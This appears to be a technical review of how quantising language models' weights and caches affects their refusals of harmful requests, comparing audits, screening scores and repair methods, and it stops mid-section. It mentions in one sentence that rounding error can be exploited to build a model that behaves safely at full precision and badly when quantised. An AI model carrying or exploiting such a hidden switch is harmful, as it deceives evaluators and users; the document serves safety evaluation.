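In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ and AWQ to round the weights of three 13-billion-parameter models to 8, 4 and 3 bits. They tested the quantised models on the MMLU exam and on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. The 8-bit versions scored almost the same as the originals. The 4-bit versions also remained trustworthy, and moderate quantisation sometimes improved ethics and fairness scores. At 3 bits, several trust scores fell considerably, with little sign of this in ordinary performance.

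These results are weaker evidence about refusals than they seem. Many of the test questions expected a fixed answer such as "agree" or "disagree", and Hong and colleagues counted any other reply, including a rambling one, as a refusal. The privacy test scored such replies as safe because they leaked nothing, while one of the robustness tests scored them as wrong answers.

A larger audit a year later, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), tested 66 quantised variants of four models, made with four post-training methods and two that involve training. No method was consistently the safest. At 4 bits, for example, QUIK was the safest method for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but the least safe for Mistral-7B-Instruct. AWQ was the safest for Mistral but weakened Llama's safety.

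Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a version of Llama whose refusals had been deliberately removed, which any good safety test should rate as unsafe. It was rated unsafe on two sets of open-ended questions, but a multiple-choice safety test did not distinguish it from the normal model. On the same multiple-choice test, the 4-bit builds scored higher on average than the 16-bit originals. Picking the safe option from a list is evidently a different skill from declining a harmful request, so an audit that relies on multiple choice may miss a loss of refusals.

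### When quantising includes training

Some audits find large losses in safety partly because the quantisation methods they test do more than round values. *Q-resafe* (2025) tested AQLM and LLM-QAT, and describes both as including fine-tuning on a supporting dataset. Before quantisation, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 0.3%. When the dataset was UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations, the rate rose to 18.5% with AQLM and 16.9% with LLM-QAT. With two datasets built from the harmful requests in AdvBench, it rose to between 71% and 83%.

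Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that full fine-tuning on Alpaca, without any rounding, raised the same model's harmfulness rate to 16.1%. The tests differ, but the similar results suggest that training caused much of the damage here. Rounding may still have contributed, since AWQ made the model less safe at both 4 and 8 bits without fine-tuning it. Kharinaev and colleagues likewise found lower safety with QLoRA and other methods that involve training.

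### Builds that kept their quality and lost their refusals

People who make or choose a build often skip the safety tests if its quality checks look fine. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined this shortcut using 51 combinations of model and format. These covered six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights, and included GGUF files at seven levels of precision, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Six of the 51 were baselines, generally the 16-bit version, leaving 45 builds to compare with them.

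BERTScore compares a model's replies with reference texts by meaning, ROUGE-L compares them by shared wording, and the third quality measure assesses coherence. The safety tests covered jailbreaks, truthfulness, social bias and refusals of AdvBench requests. Kadadekar called a build a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this definition. The Q2_K build of Mistral-7B narrowly missed it because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

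| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
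| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine hidden dangers were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. All seven would have passed a quality check, and three would have looked clearly better than their originals. Rounding is unlikely to improve a small model that much, so their higher BERTScores may only reflect changes in the length or style of the replies. A harder test of ability might have revealed some of these failures.

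The GGUF builds did much better, at least down to about 4 bits. The next table shows refusals as classified by a judge model, Google's gemma3:12b. The "rejected" column gives the number of builds that failed when Kadadekar combined all the safety checks.

| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Rejected | Largest change in judged refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
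| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

Judged refusal rates changed by at most 3 points in the six Q4_K_M builds, although one build still failed the combined checks. Some AWQ and GPTQ builds, which also store their weights at 4 bits, lost more than half their refusals. Kadadekar added the AWQ and GPTQ results to an earlier set of GGUF evaluations, so differences in software or set-up could explain part of this gap.

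The smaller losses depend on how refusals are counted. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B would not have reached the 10-point limit. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, the judge and a keyword search gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies as a check. It agreed with the first judge on 91% of the refusal labels, and all ten builds in the first table stayed in their categories. Two language models can make the same mistakes, and no person checked the labels, but the largest AWQ and GPTQ losses are far too big for ordinary judging errors to explain.

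### Why pooled correlations mislead

A quality test could still be useful if builds with higher quality generally refused more. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairs in all, and calculated the correlation separately for each model, across its builds. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. The correlation between BERTScore and the refusal rate, for instance, was positive in three models and negative in the other three.

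Putting all the builds into one calculation can hide this. Take two invented models with three builds each.

| Build | Quality | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first | 80 | 95% |
| Model A, second | 81 | 90% |
| Model A, third | 82 | 85% |
| Model B, first | 60 | 60% |
| Model B, second | 61 | 55% |
| Model B, third | 62 | 50% |

Across all six builds, the correlation between quality and refusals is 0.95, because model A is better than model B at both. Within each model, however, the build with the highest quality refuses least, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Someone choosing a build of model A by quality score would therefore pick the least safe one.

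The split signs in all 36 pairs are weaker evidence than they appear, because each correlation rests on only a few builds. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same sign only about once in 32 times, so nearly every pair would split by chance. These tests found no dependable relationship that would let quality scores stand in for safety tests, but they don't establish that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some models. The individual builds that passed on quality and failed on refusals are stronger evidence against relying on quality scores.

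### Screening builds by the way they refuse

Builds that lost refusals also tended to change the wording of the refusals they still gave. They used the original model's most common opening less often, began their replies in more varied ways and wrote longer refusals. Kadadekar turned this into a screening score, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It uses four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of openings that occur only once, how evenly the refusals are spread over different openings, and their average length. The score is

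RTSI = Σ wᵢ φᵢ,

where φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i after quantisation, rescaled so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. The weight wᵢ is larger for features that were more closely correlated with the loss of refusals. A feature with a weight of 0.3 and half the largest change adds 0.15, which is enough by itself to pass the threshold of 0.10.

With this threshold, the screen classed 23 of the 45 builds as low-risk and sent the other 22 for full safety testing, including all ten builds in the first table. Screening on the variety of openings alone would have caught nine of those ten.

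The perfect score on ten builds may overstate the screen's accuracy, because Kadadekar chose the features, weights and threshold using the same 45 builds. Recalculating the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but the features and threshold stayed fixed. Even without this problem, ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of about 72%. The screen also needs a sample of the build's replies to harmful requests, and collecting those replies is already much of the work of a direct test.

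One independent researcher ran the study, which covers only single English requests and models with up to 7 billion weights. Phi-2 is also an odd choice for measuring lost refusals, since Microsoft released it without instruction tuning or RLHF.

### Larger losses in Korean and Arabic

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found much smaller changes in English with the same two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, these methods changed the attack success rate on HEx-PHI by at most 2.3 percentage points, sometimes lowering it. Kadadekar's worst results all came from models with fewer than 3 billion weights, so model size may explain part of the difference. Al Hakim and colleagues also note that Kharinaev's team saw more consistent behaviour in larger models.

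The losses were generally larger in Korean and Arabic than in English. The researchers used the English, Korean and Arabic versions of MultiJail, an existing set of harmful instructions in several languages, and a Gemini model judged the replies. The table gives the share of safe replies.

| Model and version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, original | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
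| Gemma-7B, FP8 | 92.4% | 48.5% | 57.7% |
| Gemma-7B, AWQ | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FP8 | 82.3% | 14.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FP8 | 86.7% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
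| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

GPTQ halved Llama's share of safe replies in Arabic but lowered it by less than 5 percentage points in English. It reduced safe replies more than AWQ did in all three models, in both Korean and Arabic. GPTQ fits individual weights to its calibration text, which is normally English, so it may preserve the model's behaviour less well in other languages. Nobody has tested this explanation on these quantised models. The judge counted nonsensical replies separately, so some of the lost safe replies may have become nonsense rather than harmful answers.

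Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods, which compute the scale for the activations as each text arrives, are more stable than static ones, which fix all their settings beforehand. Most of this advantage probably comes from using more bits, however. Both dynamic methods they tested, FP8 and LLM.int8(), use 8 bits, while two of the three static ones, AWQ and GPTQ, use 4. The third, SmoothQuant, rounds weights and activations to 8 bits, and on Llama and Qwen it was almost as stable as the dynamic methods.

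The evidence that quantisation makes models less fair is weak. On StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, all five quantisation methods improved Qwen's combined score, and four of the five slightly lowered Llama's. One of the largest drops was on a test of recognising toxic comments about different groups, where the original Gemma scored 0.487 and its AWQ build scored 0.412. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the original model could not do the task either.

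### Keeping the important weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues also tried to prevent the losses by leaving some weights unrounded. They scored every weight θ by how much it matters for safety compared with general ability:

SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_gen(θ).

Each I is an average squared gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the loss. They computed I_safe from 128 AdvBench examples and I_gen from 128 general instructions in Dolly. With β set to 1, a weight with safety importance 5 and general importance 1 scores 4, and ranks above a weight with importances 6 and 8, which scores −2 even though it matters more for safety. They calculated a similar score for fairness, added the two, kept the highest-scoring 60% of the weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest with AWQ.

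On HEx-PHI, the attack success rate against Qwen was 12.7% originally, 14.0% with ordinary AWQ and 10.0% with protection. Protection made a much larger difference in other languages. Llama's share of safe replies in Korean was 15.2% originally, 9.6% with AWQ and 66.1% with protection. In Arabic, it was 31.9% originally and 89.1% with protection.

Those last figures are hard to explain as protection, because keeping a model's original weights could restore its original level of safety but shouldn't make safe replies four times as common. The mixed model may have become more likely to refuse everything in these languages. None of the tests measured over-refusal, although the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions stayed about the same on AlpacaEval.

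Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the other 40% at 4 also takes a lot of memory, an average of 11.2 bits per weight even before storing which weights are which. An FP8 model takes 8 bits per weight and stayed close to the original without any special treatment. Protecting only 20% of the weights is more practical, at an average of 6.4 bits. On Llama this gave an attack success rate of 6.7% on HEx-PHI, compared with 9.7% for the original, but lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test by 2.7 points. A rival method of choosing the weights, taken from *Q-resafe*, did worse on HEx-PHI and better on a second set of harmful instructions, so it is unclear which method finds the right weights.

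### Broken models and models that only refuse less

A quantised model can fail a safety test because it no longer refuses harmful requests or because it can no longer write a sensible reply. When Al Hakim and colleagues applied SmoothQuant to Gemma-7B, the model produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet the classifiers measured an attack success rate of 100% on two sets of harmful requests. Under the rule that Hong's team used, much of the same text would have counted as refusals. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the problem and left this version of the model out of their later comparisons.

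Quantisation can also reduce a model's general ability while leaving its refusals largely intact. GPTQ quantisation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the multiple-choice safety test from 76.5% to 34.7%, but raised the attack success rate on HEx-PHI only from 9.7% to 11.0%.

Damage to the whole model is most common at 2 bits. Kharinaev and colleagues found clear losses of both safety and factual accuracy in Llama at this precision, though AQLM, which encodes weights in groups, held up better than QuIP#. But two of Kadadekar's 2-bit builds kept nearly all their measured quality, even though their refusal rates fell by 11 to 12 points. Whole-model damage also occurred at higher precisions. The 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety, and SmoothQuant broke Gemma at 8 bits. The builds that refused less but kept their quality were mostly 4-bit, the precision people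 most often choose for a small model that still works well.

4-bit quantisation can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the model and method, according to earlier audits described in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). That paper compares rounding errors with random changes of the same size.

### What the label on a build tells a user

Bit width is mainly a guide to how much memory a build needs. An 8-bit build is a reasonable default for someone who wants to keep the original model's refusals, but at 4 bits, bit width alone is a poor guide to whether those refusals remain. In Kadadekar's study, the judged refusal rate changed by less than 3 percentage points in some 4-bit builds and by more than 50 in others.

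A quantisation method's name adds some information about how the weights were rounded, but it usually doesn't specify the calibration text or any training done during quantisation. Q4_K_M has the best record of the 4-bit formats here, perhaps partly because it keeps some sensitive matrices at about 6 bits. That record comes from one study of six small models, and two Q4_K_M files of the same model can contain different weights.

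Measuring the 16-bit model's refusal rate is no substitute for testing the quantised version. Anyone who plans to offer a 4-bit model to the public should test that exact file with harmful and harmless requests in the languages its users speak, and read enough of the replies to know whether the model is refusing, complying or writing nonsense.

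## Why does quantisation change refusals, and can it be prevented?

Some 4-bit versions refuse far less often than the original model, while others barely change or refuse more often. Three possible explanations lead to different predictions.

Quantisation may simply make a model worse at everything, including refusing. The builds that predict text worst should then also lose the most refusals.

Refusals may instead be fragile, so that any change to the weights disturbs them. Whether a chat model refuses depends mainly on the first few tokens of its response and largely on a single direction in its activations. Random noise as large as the rounding error might therefore disturb refusals as much as quantisation does. Each model's refusals would then tend to shift the same way under any 4-bit method.

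Alternatively, the effect on refusals may depend on the details of the rounding error. Two 4-bit builds of the same model move its billions of weights up or down by different amounts, so one build could make the model refuse less and the other could make it refuse more.

### Two 4-bit models that changed in opposite ways

Ege Kaya tested these explanations in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), using Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya pre-registered the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry. The main 4-bit build applied round-to-nearest to groups of 64 weights, the default format in MLX, Apple's machine-learning software.

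The models were tested in two ways. In the "forced start", the model received 562 harmful requests and had to continue from the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each. A copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed had written those tokens. In the "free start", the model received 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and wrote the whole reply itself. The software always picked the most likely token, so rerunning the same weights produced identical text. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the request asked.

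An 8-bit build of each model served as a control. It predicted harmless text almost exactly as well as the original, yet only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three models' forced-start replies matched the original's word for word. The judged label flipped on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the requests. But the flips nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A flip on one request is therefore poor evidence that quantisation has weakened refusals, and a change in the overall rate is much better evidence.

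| Change in compliance at 4 bits, in points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% originally, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%.

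The size of the Qwen result is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which build had produced them. These labels gave an increase of 19.4 points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4). The software cut replies off at 128 tokens, often just as the model began to comply, and the judge tended not to count those replies as harmful.

Llama complied less often, but it did not get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. It refused ordinary safe requests about as often as before.

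### Why general damage is a poor explanation

The most damaged builds did not change most in behaviour, which suggests that refusals do not simply fall along with general ability. Kaya measured damage by how well each build predicted the original model's replies to harmless prompts. The default 4-bit format lowered the typical probability a build gave each token of those replies by about 13% in Qwen2.5-3B and only 4% in Llama-3.2-3B, but the largest change in behaviour was in Llama. MXFP4 lowered it by 23% in Qwen2.5-3B, and in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, that build failed to stop and went on to write the user's next message. Yet its rate of harmful replies in the forced start fell by only 0.7 points, well within chance.

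*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence for a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by comparing rounding with random noise. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0 and the share of harmful replies from 10.7% to 21.0%. Noise that raised perplexity to 13.9 raised the share of harmful replies only to 15.7%. So the rounding did less general damage than the noise but weakened refusals more.

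Neither study rules out a link between changes in refusals and some other kind of ability. Kaya did not benchmark tasks such as maths or reasoning, and severe damage to a model can destroy its refusals too.

### Errors of the same size in different patterns

To separate the size of the rounding error from its pattern, Kaya made altered copies of the two models that had changed. If W is an original weight matrix and E is the rounding error, the quantised matrix is W + E. The other versions add something else to W:

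- The mirrored version uses W − E, so every weight moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.
- The shuffled versions rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights.
- The Gaussian versions replace the errors with random noise of the same overall size in each row.
- The scaled versions use half or twice the real error.

The table shows the effect of each change on the four example weights used earlier (0.12, −0.33, 0.70 and 0.21) and on the real models' compliance, in percentage points. Each model had three shuffled and three Gaussian versions.

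| Version | Example weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 0.10, −0.30, 0.70, 0.20 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | 0.11, −0.315, 0.70, 0.205 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | 0.08, −0.27, 0.70, 0.19 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored | 0.14, −0.36, 0.70, 0.22 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | 0.15, −0.34, 0.68, 0.21 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
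| Gaussian | 0.145, −0.345, 0.718, 0.225 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The results suggest that the specific quantisation error, rather than disturbance in general, was the main cause of the changes in Llama and Qwen. The six random versions changed compliance by an average of −1.1 points in Llama and +0.4 in Qwen, and both averages could be due to chance. The mirrored error seemed to reverse each model's change. Neither reversal was significant alone, but both mirrored versions differed clearly from the real builds. Behaviour also changed roughly in proportion to the size of the real error.

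Checking a build by perplexity can miss changes in refusals. The half-error version of Llama predicted text almost exactly as well as the original, with the typical probability of each token only 0.5% lower, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 percentage points lower.

The evidence is clearer for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's shuffled versions lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, almost half the real effect, so part of the change may not depend on which weight receives which error. Six random versions also give only a rough idea of the effect of random errors. Some changed Llama's compliance by 6 or 7 points, in one direction or the other. Refusals seem sensitive to errors of this size, but the particular error largely determines whether the model refuses more or less.

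### Other 4-bit formats

Different quantisation methods produce different errors, so they should also produce different changes in behaviour. Kaya found that they did.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLX default | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | Unusable build | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
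| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M changed neither model significantly, which fits its good record in Kadadekar's audit. Its extra half bit per weight is not enough to explain this result, because an MLX build with groups of 32 also uses 5.0 bits per weight and raised Qwen's compliance by 4.1 points.

MXFP4 and the default format both made Llama comply less, although their errors in the model pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a typical cosine of 0.07. This fits the specific-error explanation less well. Even a small overlap between the errors may matter, or Llama may tend to refuse more after structured rounding. The random versions couldn't test the second possibility, because randomising an error destroys its structure.

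These results come from three small models from two developers and may not carry over to larger models. They also may not carry over to most real services, which choose tokens at random rather than always taking the most likely one. The two tests also used different prompts. When the software started Llama's replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the difference between the original and the 4-bit build nearly disappeared, so Llama's change depended on the model writing its own opening. None of Kaya's measurements could predict which builds would change, although no 8-bit build changed significantly.

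### Which refusals are easiest to flip

A model's margin is the gap between its scores for two options, such as a first token that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the refusal token "I" scores 3.0 and the answer token "Sure" scores 2.8, the margin is 0.2. A rounding error that changes the gap by 0.5 can reverse that choice, but it could not if the margin were 4.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns this idea into a simple model. If m is the original margin and ε is the change caused by quantisation, the new margin is m + ε. The study treats ε as random noise with a bell-curve distribution centred on zero and a typical size σ. The probability of a reversal is then

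P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. A decision with a margin of σ flips about 16% of the time, one with a margin of 2σ about 2%, and one with a margin of 3σ about 0.1%.

The study tested this on reward models, which score replies instead of writing them. In 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips were on comparisons with an original margin below 2σ. These flips could leave accuracy almost unchanged. One 3-billion-weight reward model changed 2.68% of its decisions at 4 bits, while its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points.

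The formula worked less well for language models acting as judges, underestimating the flips in two of six cases. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. These judges also reversed decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ, which should almost never happen under this kind of noise.

Muhammed Razan and Gademsetti Shivam (2026) compared the effects of random weight noise and real 4-bit errors on refusals. According to Kaya's summary, the noise model predicted too few flips in the first token, and the refusals that broke were those that were weakest in the original model. In a study of sixteen models, Zekun Wu and colleagues (2026) concluded that quantisation shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which tests the idea on a different kind of model, describes the proposed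 shrinkage as roughly linear. Shrinking every margin by the same proportion could not reverse a choice by itself, since a positive margin would stay positive, but it would make choices easier for other errors to reverse.

Margins help explain which requests flip, but the direction of the overall change also depends on how many refusals and answers are close to the boundary. Suppose a model narrowly refuses 300 requests and narrowly answers 100. If noise reverses 10% of each group, 30 refusals become answers and only 10 answers become refusals, so compliance rises even though both groups flip at the same rate. This could be why noise increased harmful replies at every strength that Liu and colleagues tried. Their model started by refusing most requests, so more refusals than answers could flip. Kaya's Llama already complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts, so many of its answers could flip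 to refusals.

### The refusal direction survives

Rounding could also damage the internal direction that controls refusal. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for this damage in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They recomputed the refusal direction after quantising each model with LLM.int8() or AWQ and found it at the same layer and token position as before. Its cosine similarity to the original direction was at least 0.99 for both models under both methods. Erasing the direction still made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it still made them refuse harmless ones.

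Pruning, which sets many weights to zero, lowered the cosine much more than quantisation did, to between 0.34 and 0.90, and the pruned models were generally easier to attack. Chhabra and Khalili therefore argue that quantised models are safer because they keep the original refusal mechanism. But they reported attack success rates only for the original and pruned models, so they didn't show that the quantised versions refused as often as before.

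Kaya's results show that an intact refusal direction is not enough, because the activations can still move along it. At the start of Qwen's forced-start replies, the 4-bit build's activations were 0.80 units lower along this direction than the original's, which fits its higher compliance. But the activations also fell by 0.66 units in one of the Gaussian versions and by 0.61 in MXFP4, and neither version became more compliant. In the free start, the 4-bit build's activations fell further, by 1.42 units, without a significant change in behaviour. The refusal direction remains a useful control, but how far the activations move along it doesn't reliably predict how a quantised model will behave.

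A quantised model could also recognise danger and still fail to refuse. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) measures recognition separately from refusal. Just before the reply begins, the researchers find the 100 tokens that each layer's activations most favour as output and count those related to risk, illegality or refusal. Their score is the probability that a harmful prompt produces a higher count than a harmless prompt with alarming wording, so 0.5 means that the model doesn't distinguish them. They tested six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and report substantially different effects at different precisions. Comparing the score with the replies can help show whether a model that stopped refusing had also stopped recognising harm, which the replies alone don't reveal.

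### Changing what quantisation tries to preserve

Ordinary quantisation methods are designed to keep a model's outputs close to the original's, and they give refusals no special weight. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces contrastive alignment quantisation, whose objective keeps the quantised model close to the chat model and pushes it away from the base version, which has had no safety training.

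It works on transformations that make the weights easier to round. The software multiplies a weight matrix by another matrix T and the inputs by the inverse of T. Without rounding, this leaves the output unchanged, just as AWQ's scaling of columns does, but a good choice of T reduces the effect of outliers. The method chooses T by minimising

L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_quantised) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_quantised),

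where each p is a model's probabilities for the next token. It computes the first term on the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely and the second on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. The constant α, usually 0.75, sets the strength of the push away from the base model.

The method needs both versions of the model and 128 samples of ordinary Wikipedia text, but no safety data. Choosing the transformations for a 7-billion-weight model took 26 minutes, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, which the method builds on. Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is much harsher than rounding the weights alone. The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

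| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 62.6% | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| GPTQ | 36.6% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| OSTQuant | 57.5% | 48.9% | 66.5% |
| Contrastive alignment quantisation | 60.1% | 49.7% | 66.8% |

The improvements over OSTQuant are small, and on Llama-3.1-8B they depend on α. With α at 0.5 instead of 0.75, accuracy was 58.1%, only 0.6 points above OSTQuant. SafetyBench is also a weak test of refusals, since Kharinaev and colleagues found that a multiple-choice safety test couldn't detect a model whose refusals they had removed. However, Wee and colleagues report that their Qwen2-7B build also resisted harmful requests from AdvBench better than the other methods' builds.

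The objective also has a weakness. Wee and colleagues claim that the unfiltered version of their loss is lowest when the quantised model exactly matches the chat model, but the formula doesn't support this. If the base model gives a token a probability of 50% and the chat model gives it 10%, the loss can keep falling as the quantised model's probability drops below 10% towards zero. Their experiments show the danger, as perplexity with α at 1 rose to about 69,000 without token filtering but stayed at 8.4 with it.

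It is also unclear how much the push away from the base model has to do with safety. Wikipedia text contains few requests that a model should refuse, so the difference between the two models on that text reflects chat training in general. The idea that a quantised model partly reverts to its base version also doesn't fit Kaya's Llama, which refused more after quantisation.

### Repairing the quantised model

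A developer can also restore refusals after quantisation. *Q-resafe* does this by using the original model to help build a dataset of safety examples, then training the quantised model on it with DPO. The training changes only the weights that matter most for safety, which should preserve the model's general ability. *Q-resafe* reports that the repaired models were about as safe as the originals, with little loss of usefulness.

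This approach needs safety data and a further round of training. Wee and colleagues also object that it works only when the activations stay at higher precision and that it mixes several precisions in one model, which gives up part of the saving. Choosing the right weights is also difficult. Al Hakim and colleagues got mixed results when they tested Q-resafe's selection method against their own. *Q-realign* (2026) proposes combining the safety repair with quantisation instead of adding a separate stage.

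### Making refusals robust before rounding

The developer of a chat model can try to make its refusals less sensitive to later changes. Liu and colleagues first give a model 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then a short refinement stage that tests how it behaves when its weights move. For a random direction v and a small distance β, the software measures the loss f at two nearby points and estimates the gradient as

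g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v.

If the loss is 0.9 on one side and 0.7 on the other, the update moves the weights towards the side with the lower loss. Over many random directions, these updates favour weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The method concentrates on the layers where noise or rounding most increases the loss on safety examples. The safety training took 19 minutes, and the refinement, which uses the same safety dataset, took about two and a half minutes.

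The table shows the share of harmful replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct after quantisation, according to two judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3.

| Version before quantisation | 4-bit weights: HarmBench, Llama Guard | 4-bit weights and activations: HarmBench, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0%, 18.3% | 25.7%, 37.0% |
| After extra safety training | 9.0%, 8.3% | 14.7%, 25.0% |
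| After refinement | 9.0%, 7.3% | 12.3%, 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The refinement helped more under the harsher form of quantisation, but made little difference with 4-bit weights alone, according to either judge. It also led to fewer harmful replies on average than ten more steps of ordinary training, so the benefit was not just due to longer training. Liu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, though, and extra safety training can easily make a model refuse harmless requests.

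These remedies are all for people who want the model they quantise to stay safe. Someone can also deliberately use rounding error to make a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised. Passing safety checks at full precision therefore does not show that a quantised copy is safe.

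## Does compressing the key-value cache change refusals?

Compressing the key-value cache, which the model fills afresh in every conversation, can change refusals even when the weights stay at 16 bits. In tests on eleven models, an 8-bit cache changed few refusals, while a 2-bit cache removed about half or more of them in every model. At 3 and 4 bits, the effect ranged from almost nothing to the loss of most refusals.

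### What the cache stores

For each token, every attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the newest token's query with the key of every earlier token, which gives each of them a relevance score. It rescales the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the values. In symbols,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where softmax is the rescaling and d is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of computing them again for each new token.

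Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads that store a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes

32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore takes about 1 GB. Fifty users with conversations of that length need about 52 GB, more than three times the 16 GB that the weights take.

### Rounding entries or dropping them

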